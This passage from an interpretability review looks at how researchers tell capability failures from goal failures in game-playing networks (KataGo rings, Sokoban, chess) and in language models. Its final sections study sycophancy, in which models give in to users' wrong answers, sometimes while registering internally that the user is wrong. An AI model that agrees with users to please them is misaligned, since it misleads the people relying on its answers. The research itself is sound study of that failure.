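They also compared nine checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. The adversary had learned to beat the middle one. The two newest had trained on some games that started from ring positions. The oldest and newest were each about a billion training steps from the middle one, so the older checkpoints show roughly how much ordinary training changes the network over that distance.

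Using the board with a doomed ring from the researcher's game, they measured how much each checkpoint differed from the middle network at each layer:

difference = max |a′ − a| / max |a|

Here a is an activation in the middle network, a′ is the same activation in the other checkpoint, and each maximum is over the whole layer. The division is needed because activations tend to be larger in later layers.

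The checkpoints differed little up to about layer 11. The newest one then gradually diverged, more clearly from layer 16 and sharply around layers 21 and 22. A single extreme activation could have produced this result, so the researchers repeated the comparison using the average activation of each channel. This time the checkpoints looked similar up to layer 21, after which both ring-trained ones diverged from the rest.

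Wang and colleagues suggest that the misjudgement arises in the later layers, perhaps around layer 21, which is compatible with Wu's idea that counts travel round the ring repeatedly. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du points out that information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points per layer. At that speed, a count would take ten layers to go round a ring of 20 stones before starting to repeat. However, judging any large group correctly also takes many layers, so the timing is only weak evidence for repeated counting.

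The curves show where retraining changed the network, which may not be where the original error began. For example, the early layers might still produce a false count that the later layers have learned to give less weight to. The paper gives these curves only for a board with a ring, so we can't tell how much of the change would also appear on ordinary boards.

### Two channels that change across the whole board

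On the board with the ring, two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed between the middle network and the newest one at every point. The clearest were M4 and K15 (channel labels, not points on the Go board). Layer 25 looked fairly similar in the two networks. Some early layers also had channels that differed across the whole board, but only slightly.

The researchers then kept the middle network fixed and compared its activations on the two boards of each pair:

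- **The researcher's game:** Breaking the ring changed the same channels, and in a similar way to retraining the network.
- **The board made by hand:** The same channels stood out, but the changes had the opposite sign. The researchers found that the sign depends on whose turn it is.
- **The safe ring:** M4 and K15 still stood out, but less strongly. The researchers' hypothesis is that the group is safe regardless of any illusion the ring creates.
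- **The control:** Neither channel behaved unusually.

Retraining the network's weights and breaking the ring on the board both reduce the error and affect the same channels. The control makes it unlikely that these channels respond to just any small change in the stones.

The result for the safe ring is harder to interpret, because the second board in that pair has a gap that could still close. The team's Go expert thought KataGo probably treats a ring with one stone missing as a ring. If so, the network may have treated both boards as rings, which would explain why the difference is faint. Researchers could test this with a board where an enemy stone permanently blocks the gap.

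### What the two channels might represent

M4 and K15 might respond to the closed shape itself, to the mistaken assessment that the group is safe, or simply to which player is winning. The network's estimate of its winning chances changes sharply when a doomed ring breaks, so any channel that tracks this estimate would change too.

Several of the results fit this last explanation. A fact about one group would most naturally appear at that group's stones, but these channels change across the whole board. KataGo can spread a summary of the position that widely because some of its components combine information from the entire board within a single layer, as Wu describes in Go Magic's edited interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The channels' dependence on whose turn it is also makes sense if they track how well the player to move is doing. They changed least when the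 ring was safe or when both boards had a broken ring, when the network's estimate should also change less.

A different control would help: pairs of boards without rings in which a small change decides the game, for example by giving a large group its second eye. If M4 and K15 changed as much on these pairs as they do for rings, they would probably be tracking the expected result.

Wang and colleagues also caution that the channels, though seemingly the most strongly affected, may not be the root cause, because layer 26 comes after the layers where the networks begin to diverge. The study used only four pairs, two of them from the same game. They did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, or decode the network's estimates of how many liberties or eyes the ring had.

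Tseng and colleagues later wrote that the best Go engines "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. They inferred this from how the engines play, but the activations support only a weaker claim. KataGo's later layers respond when a ring closes, though this response may reflect the resulting error rather than a representation of the shape as a ring.

### A misjudged ring or a wrong target

The minimal pairs are already some evidence that KataGo misjudges the position. Breaking the ring hardly affects the outcome of best play, so a network that judged both boards correctly would value them about equally, whether its goal was to win, to win by as much as possible or even to lose. One exception is a network whose goal is to beat a copy of itself, because the copy would also misjudge the closed ring.

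The effect of retraining is less useful for the diagnosis, because both systems improved without any change to their rewards. KataGo handled rings better after retraining, and the CoinRun agents got better at reaching moved coins when researchers varied the coin's position in a few training levels.

If KataGo represents the ring incorrectly, some of its activations should encode a false fact, such as too many liberties or eyes. This error should appear when the ring closes and disappear when it breaks. A network with the wrong target would have no such error to correct. The table also includes a network that represents the board correctly but wrongly predicts what will happen to the ring.

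| Test on a doomed ring | Misreads the board | Makes a wrong forecast | Has the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the number of liberties and eyes | Too many | Correct | Correct |
| Ask which player will end up with the ring's points | The ring's owner | The ring's owner | The attacker |
| Copy in the activations for liberties and eyes from the board with the broken ring | Corrects the estimate | Little effect | Little effect |

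No published study seems to have run any of these tests on ring positions, although researchers have used similar methods on other problems in Go and in other board games.

### Decoding liberties and eyes

According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu's paper introducing KataGo, the network's input includes liberty counts only for groups with one, two or three liberties. A probe could read these counts without revealing anything the network had computed itself, so a test of a liberty probe should use groups with at least four liberties.

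These inputs are further evidence against a simple miscount. In games where KataGo's estimate collapses only one move before the capture, the ring has three liberties or fewer by then, because each move can fill only one. KataGo therefore received the correct count as input and still predicted a win. It may have given more weight to an incorrect count that it computed itself, or it may have been wrong about something else, such as the number of eyes.

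In a comment on Du's post, Wu recommends starting with eyes for other reasons. Wu expects the network to track how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group, which is more useful than the literal number of liberties. For example, a group with two liberties, one of them an eye, takes three moves to capture if the opponent has to connect some stones before safely filling the other liberty. A probe trained on literal liberties could therefore appear to find errors where the network's estimate was tactically sensible.

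Eyes are simpler than liberties because a group with two eyes is nearly always safe. If the network counted one eye twice while going round a ring, it would rate the group as almost certainly alive. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect because the number a group needs depends on the groups around it.

Wu's interview with Go Magic describes another way to misjudge the eyes of a looped group. Players often judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false and won't protect the group. This rule can fail on a loop, where two eyes that look false may keep the group alive. A network that relied on the rule would count too few eyes and underestimate the group. Repeated counting would make it count too many, which fits the ring attack better because the attack exploits overconfidence, but a probe could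 test for both errors.

Suitable positions already exist. The ring positions Wu added to KataGo's training included sets that showed the same group with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that looked false but were real. Researchers could generate many more by computer, as *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did for the board game Hex, creating boards with and without the concepts it studied. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained linear probes on Go networks using 10,000 games with human commentary. Commentators rarely have reason to discuss large rings, so computer-generated boards would be more useful here.

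Researchers should train the probe on groups that do not form rings and then test it on rings at every layer. If the training data included correctly labeled rings, the probe might learn to compensate for the network's error. If the network is counting repeatedly, the decoded number should keep rising through the layers when the ring is closed and level off when it is broken. If the network instead makes a fixed error in judging the shape, that error would more likely appear at one stage and then stay about the same.

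Another test is to compare networks of different depths. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a small network, posted in April 2025, whose six blocks are too few to take in the whole board at once, and warns that it may be unusually weak with very large groups. Local messages in this network could not travel all the way round a large ring, so repeated counting should not inflate its estimate in the same way. If it overrated closed rings as much as deeper networks do, but was accurate on similar broken rings, the error would need another explanation.

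### Copying activations from the broken ring

To find out whether M4 and K15 affect KataGo's judgement, researchers could run the network on the closed ring but replace those two channels with their activations from the broken ring. They could score the result as

effect = (V_patched − V_closed) / (V_broken − V_closed),

where V is the estimated chance of winning. Suppose the estimate is 95% with the ring closed and 5% with it broken. If the replacement lowers the first figure to 23%, the effect is 0.8, meaning that it removes 80% of the difference. Copying the channels in the other direction should make KataGo overrate the broken ring. Replacing other channels chosen at random would show how much of the effect is specific to these two.

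Du used a similar measure to study how Leela Zero evaluates ladders, a common sequence of forced moves in Go. Across 50 pairs of boards, replacing a single channel in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the difference in the network's preference for a move. But the channel's activations barely changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. The channel therefore strongly affected how the network evaluated ladders without detecting them, and M4 and K15 might do the same for rings in KataGo.

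A large effect at layer 26 would still not identify the error, because replacing a channel that tracks the winning chances would also correct the estimate. Replacing activations in earlier layers, and only at the points around the ring, would be more informative. If this corrected the estimate, those activations would probably carry the mistaken judgement of the group.

The two pairs with doomed rings can't show whether the change would improve KataGo's moves, since no move can save those groups. To find out, researchers would need positions where the ring can still escape, such as the last-chance positions that the expert on Wang's team selected.

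Researchers would also have to check why KataGo defended the ring. An early version of KataGo often survived one of the adversary's attacks on large groups, but the expert did not think it understood the danger. When it was far ahead, it played many defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group. An edit that lowered KataGo's estimate of its winning chances in general could have the same effect. A good test would therefore include a second large group that is safe. If the edit had corrected an error about the ring, KataGo should defend the ring and leave the safe group alone.

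Leela Zero may be a better network for these experiments. It also misjudges rings, but its input contains only the stone positions over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. Du chose it over KataGo partly because KataGo's extra inputs include some of what researchers want to see the network compute.

Another approach is to look for features without choosing channels in advance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extracted interpretable features from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and tested them with interventions. A similar method could identify the features that change when a Go ring closes, including any spread across many channels.

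### Asking KataGo who will own the ring

The easiest test would use KataGo's existing prediction of which player will own each point at the end of the game. KataGo uses this output to speed up training but not to choose moves.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used these predictions to map control of the board in one of Lee Sedol's games. The values run from +1 (Black will own the point) to −1 (White will). The study also compared the predictions with estimates from Leela Zero, which played each position out 200 times. For ring positions, agreement between the two engines would be little evidence that they are right, because both misjudge rings.

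Suppose Black has a doomed ring and KataGo is playing Black without search. If the output is close to +1 at the ring's stones, KataGo predicts that Black will keep them, which fits its high estimate of Black's winning chances. If the output is close to −1, KataGo predicts that Black will lose them. The high estimate could then come from an error in combining predictions for different parts of the board, or from a target other than winning under the rules.

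Researchers could also look for the same information in earlier layers. In his comment on Du's post, Wu recalls finding activations that resembled a map of territory in a small network trained only to predict human moves. If KataGo has something similar, researchers could use a probe to find the first layer where a doomed ring appears to belong to the player whose stones form it. That layer would be a better place to try an edit than layer 26.

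The ownership test can't rule out that KataGo learned to beat copies of itself. KataGo learned to predict ownership from games between copies, so a prediction that the ring will survive might be correct for a game in which neither player notices the danger. But the number of eyes a ring has doesn't depend on who is playing. If a probe also found too many eyes when the ring was closed, and correcting that count fixed the estimate, that would be much stronger evidence that KataGo misreads the board.

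## Planning failures in Sokoban, Go ladders and chess

An agent can represent the board correctly, aim for the right target and still fail because it doesn't work out how to get there. This was one possible explanation for the maze agent's behavior, but the studies of that agent did not decode a planned route. Researchers have decoded planned routes from networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and found related evidence of look-ahead in Go and chess networks.

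### Reading plans from a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Its network has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels the size of the board, so it has 32 activations for every square.

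The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square, so it had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself. The probes were far more accurate than similar ones given the raw board, and their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The network sometimes started with a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

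To test whether the decoded paths steer the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited the activations at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w,

where g is the square's activations and w is the probe's weights for a particular answer. They marked the short route "never" and marked the start of the long route with the direction to take. In the last layer, these edits made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push the box the long way in 80.6%. Edits using untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

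In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Edits based on the probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, and often failed when the new direction would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The plan at one square therefore strongly influences the agent, but information from other squares also affects what it does.

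In a later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. In some channels, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box there will go right. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as holding paths. Erasing what those channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

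The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time. When a path hits a wall, the wall produces negative activations that travel back along the path and weaken it, so another route can take over. When the researchers forced the activations at a wall to be positive in one level, the decoded plan ran straight through the wall. This shows what a wrong forecast can look like inside a network, although the researchers caused the fault themselves.

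### Extra computation before the first move

Bush and colleagues also studied failures in the unedited network. They designed 200 levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to solve. The agent solved none of these levels.

This could look like a goal failure. In the usual training setup, filling a target earns a small reward immediately and finishing the level earns a larger one, so the agent might have learned to fill the nearest target.

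The researchers then made the agent stand still for a few steps at the start while its network kept running. With enough of these *thinking steps*, it solved the vast majority of the levels. In a related set, it solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without thinking steps, but needed three to reach that rate with 14-square corridors.

The decoded plans suggest why. In the examples with long corridors, the agent at first planned to push the near box straight onto the target. During the thinking steps, a planned path extended backward from the far end of the corridor. When this path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent pushed the near box out of the way. An agent whose only goal was to fill the nearest target would have had no reason to change its plan.

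Bush and colleagues could also repair the failure without thinking steps, by editing the activations at the corridor entrance to indicate that the agent would step into the corridor. This did not specify what to do with the box, but when they made the edit in the second layer, the agent often moved the box aside first and solved the level.

This is the best evidence here for a planning failure, because it comes from levels the agent failed and the repair changed only the plan. The researchers did not separately test whether the network had detected the far box and target, but it probably had, because a path later grew from that end of the corridor.

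Thinking steps also help on ordinary levels, though much less. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without these steps, the network placed its first box about four steps too early on the levels it could solve only with the extra time.

The network sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box. On a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions, the decoded plans scored 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The plans also grew faster during the circles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37. When the researchers gave the network six thinking steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Someone watching only the agent's path could easily mistake the circling for confusion.

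### Failures that more thinking does not fix

Some planning failures remain however long the network runs. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network, which had trained on 10 × 10 boards, to larger boards and tested it on levels with one long zig-zag route. It solved these levels on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, regardless of the number of thinking steps.

In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this failure by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.2. The network then solved a 16 × 16 zig-zag level that it had failed, and similar levels up to 25 × 25. Apparently it had been unable to sustain such a long path, even with more time. To use larger boards, the researchers had replaced the network's final layers with a less accurate substitute, which may have made the task harder. But the substitute can't fully explain the failure if strengthening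 the path was enough to fix it.

A plan can also go out of date. Bush and colleagues show five levels in which they removed a wall partway through, opening a shorter route. The decoded plan switched to the new route in three levels but not in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. Alternatively, the network may still have represented the wall as present, which would be a perceptual failure. A probe for walls at that square could distinguish these explanations.

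### Ladders in Go

In a Go ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group on every move, and the defender keeps extending the group to escape. The stones form a staircase across the board, and the group normally dies when it reaches the edge. If one of the defender's stones is already in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, the group can connect to it and escape.

Whether to start a ladder therefore depends on something that may happen many moves later. Du tested whether Leela Zero's network could judge this without search. On average, the network gave the attacker's next move a probability of about 40% without a breaker and about 3% with one.

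Most of this difference comes from the channel described in the previous section, which responds much the same way when there is no ladder. It responds to the breaker within the first five layers, about as early as information from that point could reach it. The network may therefore be checking for a stone in a certain direction rather than working through the ladder move by move. If so, it can give the right answer without forming anything like the paths in the Sokoban network.

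Du studied ladders of only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less well. Du suspects long ladders are rare in the training games because players seldom play them out. The study therefore explains part of how the network succeeds, but does not examine what happens inside the network when it fails.

Distance could be one cause of those failures. Information can travel only about ten points in five layers, so information about a more distant breaker would reach the channel too late. Researchers could check whether the channel still responds to breakers when the network misjudges a ladder. If it does, a later part of the network must be losing the information or failing to use it.

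### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. They studied its policy network, without search, on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

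They replaced the activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position. Replacing those for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the destination of the first move, and trained a probe to predict the later move.

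These experiments covered only puzzles that the network solved, and only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines. How much it looked ahead varied greatly between positions. Neither study establishes what goes wrong inside the network when it misses a good move.

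### Correct moves that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied such failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, which passes the activations from a middle layer directly to the network's output stage. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The winning line ended in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles.

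The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still present. A probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in the solved ones. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of puzzles, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten ones. Cutting a single connection between the destinations of the two moves reduced the odds of the correct first move by a factor of about 4.5 or more in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. The network was therefore still using the later move, but not enough to make the correct first move its top choice.

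The network tended to reject risky moves. The solution involved sacrificing material in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move in its place. To measure this tendency at each layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) Δc(m), summing over legal moves m,

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to a move and Δc(m) is how much the move changes a feature of the position, such as the safety of the player's king. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that made the player safer.

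They then edited a late layer to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the edit. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 519 more and lost 129 that it had previously solved. Random edits helped much less.

### A planning fault or a preference for safety

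The forgotten puzzles could be seen as goal failures. Safe moves usually help to win games, so safety could have become a proxy for winning that fails when the player needs to make a sacrifice. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the chosen one. Under the scheme from the start of this report, the forecast would be right but the choice of target would be wrong.

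But a preference for safe moves can also be a rule of thumb for winning. The final layer, where most of the correct moves disappear, makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version without the final layer was rated 1670. A network that used safety to judge which moves were likely to win would make the same mistakes in unusual positions as one that valued safety for its own sake.

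The value output does not settle the matter. Sandmann and colleagues obtained its estimates by running the network again on the positions after each move, so the network may not have had those estimates when it chose. Some of the quiet moves may also have been good enough to win, because the alternatives in these puzzles must be much worse than the correct move but not necessarily losing.

The Sokoban network gives another reason to be cautious about inferring a goal from a preference. It usually takes the shorter of two routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign in the 2025 study that its path channels represent a route's length. Its apparent preference came from the way it builds plans, in which the shorter path tends to connect first and suppress the other. They used this to make the agent take the longer route.

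Giving the chess engine more search also helps, as the table shows. Each node is a position that the engine examines.

| Nodes searched | Forgotten puzzles in which the engine found the first move |
|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Search relies on the value output, which usually favoured the correct move, so it could correct either a bad plan or too strong a preference for safety. A correction by search therefore does not show that the network had failed to plan. Thinking steps in Sokoban are more informative because they only let the same network run for longer.

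Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that produced the network's training targets. On average, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training method would not have rewarded the network for playing safe in these positions. They conclude that the failure lies in the network and not in its training objective. The network could still have learned the wrong goal, because an agent can learn a proxy even when its reward is correct.

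The evidence most strongly supports the narrower conclusion that the network found the correct move but gave too much weight to safety in its final choice. This differs from the Sokoban failures, where the plan itself was incomplete.

### A possible signature of failed planning

The Sokoban results suggest that when a network fails at planning, the board and target should still be decodable from its internals, the plan should be missing, incomplete or wrong, and more computation should often help. The Sokoban, Go and chess cases support this to different degrees.

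| Failure | Board and target | Plan | More computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked corridors in Sokoban | Probably represented, since a path later grows from the far end | Has not yet reached the entrance | Helps, as does adding the missing step |
| Long zig-zags in Sokoban | Not tested separately | Apparently too long for the network to sustain | Does not help, but stronger path weights do |
| Unusually short or long ladders in Go | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
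| Forgotten puzzles in chess | Later moves are decodable | Present but overruled | Search helps |

The corridor levels fit the signature best. The zig-zags show that a failure can fit it even if extra computation doesn't help, and the forgotten puzzles show that improvement with extra computation is not enough to identify a missing plan. The state of the plan is therefore more useful for diagnosis than whether the agent improves with time.

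None of these studies examined an agent known to have the wrong goal, so it is unclear whether goal failures lack this pattern. Researchers could train a Sokoban agent on levels where the targets are always in the same part of the board, then test it with the targets elsewhere. If the agent learned to push boxes to the old location, its decoded paths should be complete but lead to the wrong squares. Thinking steps should help it reach those squares more reliably, without redirecting it to the real targets.

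## Language models that answer wrongly from ignorance or to please

Language models make it easier to compare the two kinds of failure, because researchers can produce both with the same question. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may never have learned that the capital is Canberra. It may have learned this but failed to use it, perhaps because the prompt contained other wrong answers. Or the user may have suggested Sydney, and the model may have learned in training that people approve when it agrees with them.

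Wrong answers caused by missing knowledge or slips are capability failures, at least in a loose sense, since they can occur in conditions much like those in training. Agreeing with users to please them, a form of *sycophancy*, would be a goal failure, with approval as the proxy goal.

### Sorting wrong answers by what the model can recall

Researchers call a fluent but false answer a *hallucination*. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) sorted the hallucinations of three models (versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma). They first had each model answer every trivia question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with some randomness. They labelled a question known to a model if all six answers were correct and unknown if none were. They set aside the rest, about 5% of the questions.

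They then asked the known questions again in four altered settings. The mildest included an instruction to be accurate. The harshest, called snowballing, put three questions with wrong answers before the real one. Depending on the model and setting, the models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. Under snowballing, Mistral changed its answer for the colour of the stars on the US flag from white to red. Even the instruction to be accurate led Llama to change its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

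Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the slips, but at most 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. By Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test, a model is therefore capable of answering many of the questions it slips on. When a slip follows earlier wrong answers, as in snowballing, it might even be a goal failure, because language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text with three wrong answers may well continue with a fourth.

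The "unknown" label is also uncertain, because some apparent ignorance may be knowledge that rarely shows up in a model's answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that if a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that five random samples will all miss it.

### What probes can separate

Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at the end of an answer to classify the answer as correct, a slip or an error from ignorance. The probes were right 60% to 70% of the time under snowballing and about 50% in the other settings, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations therefore carry some information about the cause of an error, but too little to diagnose a single answer with confidence.

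Some of that information may be about the question itself, since the facts a model lacks are probably more obscure. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a way to reduce this problem by training a probe only on questions the model can answer, comparing the correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model.

The probes transferred fairly well between settings. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to tell slips from correct answers in the snowballing setting, then tested it on prompts about a student who needs only half marks. In a middle layer, it was on average about 5% less accurate than a probe trained on those prompts.

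Slips differ between models. On one set of questions, the overlap between what two models knew was about 0.8, where 1 means identical sets, but the overlap between their slips on questions both knew was only 0.1 to 0.36. One model's slips are therefore poor labels for another's, and probes trained on generic wrong answers always did worse than probes trained on the model's own.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred a probe between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probe separated questions that a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from questions it never answered correctly. The transferred probe kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Models may therefore represent not having an answer in similar ways, even though they make mistakes on different questions. However, the model had declined to answer in most of the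 cases without a correct answer, so the probe may mainly detect that the model is about to refuse.

### Familiar names and confident inventions

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or make something up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 that affect which it does. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by

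separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

The feature with the most consistent score across the four subjects was active on "Michael Jordan" but not on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". A similar search for the opposite pattern found a feature that was active on the misspelling.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question, including one about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss, but lowered refusals only slightly overall. The edits were about twice the size of the activations they changed.

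The features also affect recall. *Attention heads* are components that move information from earlier parts of a text to later ones, and some retrieve facts from a name. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to familiar names, so a model could fail to recall a fact it has stored if the feature activates by mistake.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced related circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits override this, sometimes wrongly (IBM, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*). When the researchers activated familiarity signals for Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, the model began to invent an answer.

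This kind of misfire is a capability failure, because the network has a wrong signal about what it can recall. It could also happen with real names, since the network can recognise a name without having the relevant fact. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that Gemma 2 2B places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

Some made-up answers need another explanation, because the model has an internal sign that it doesn't know the answer and answers anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that was more active before a random wrong answer than before a random right one 73% of the time (an AUROC of 0.73), where chance would give 50%. The post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* found that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. A model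 that registers a lack of knowledge and still guesses might have learned that guessing is rewarded.

### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Researchers have to rule out ignorance before treating a model's agreement as sycophancy. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) tested for ignorance by asking two models, outside the original conversation, which of two statements was true. The models chose correctly over 98% of the time, and over 95% of the time on claims they had accepted as soon as a user made them.

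Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, searched three models for the point where a user's opinion takes effect. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user named a wrong option. They copied activations at the end of the prompt from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time.

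In Llama 3.1 8B, copying activations began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. A control experiment swapped the letters of two options, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion. Copying activations between runs with the original and swapped letters had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the end of the prompt several layers before the network retrieves an answer.

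In one model, a small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Silencing them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Mostly the same heads mattered when the user described an answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen the lightest element, so they do more than copy a word. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

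Later heads retrieve the answer. Probes on these heads could read the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, and the user's wrong answer when the user gave one. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) supports a similar account, in which the late heads copy whichever option they attend to and persuasion changes which option that is.

In such runs, the model may never prepare the correct answer for output. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used the logit lens, like the chess study of forgotten puzzles, to see which answer a model favoured at each layer. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the model never strongly favoured the correct answer. This is evidence against the idea that a sycophantic model first settles on Canberra and then hides it. But the logit lens only detects answers in the form the output stage uses. It misses the opinion signal that Chen and colleagues found in earlier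 layers, and it could miss the correct answer too.

### Whether the model registers that the user is wrong

Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models detect a user's error even when they agree with it. In twelve open models, many of the attention heads that respond most strongly to a user's false belief are also among those that respond most strongly to false statements presented alone. Silencing these shared heads in a small Gemma model raised its sycophancy rate from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%).

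This shows that the heads help the model resist a wrong user. It is weaker evidence about the 28% of cases where the model already agreed, because the increase in agreement must come from cases where it had been resisting. Pandey found the heads by comparing prompts that contained wrong opinions with prompts that contained correct ones, rather than by comparing runs in which the model gave in with runs in which it resisted. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that these heads reflect truthfulness more than the user's opinion.

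*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared cases where a model abandoned its original answer to match the user with cases where it kept that answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements barely separated the two, with an AUROC of about 0.55, while probes trained on the sycophantic cases scored above 0.95. The network's state therefore differs when it gives in, but it does not closely resemble its state for an ordinary false statement.

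*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also found a clear internal difference between agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the middle layers. This result fits Pandey's view because a signal for whether the user's claim is true could produce it, but it does not show why the model agreed.

The correct answer is easier to find inside the model when the user only asks "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that this pushback involves mostly different attention heads, several of which strongly encode the correct answer and appear to suppress it. But the model had given that answer earlier in the conversation, so a probe could be picking it up from the text.

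When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text may also reveal sycophancy. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations at the end of each sentence to predict how strongly such models leaned towards the user's answer. The best probe explained 74% of the variation. Activations detected sycophancy better than the text did in one Llama model, but worse in a Falcon model.

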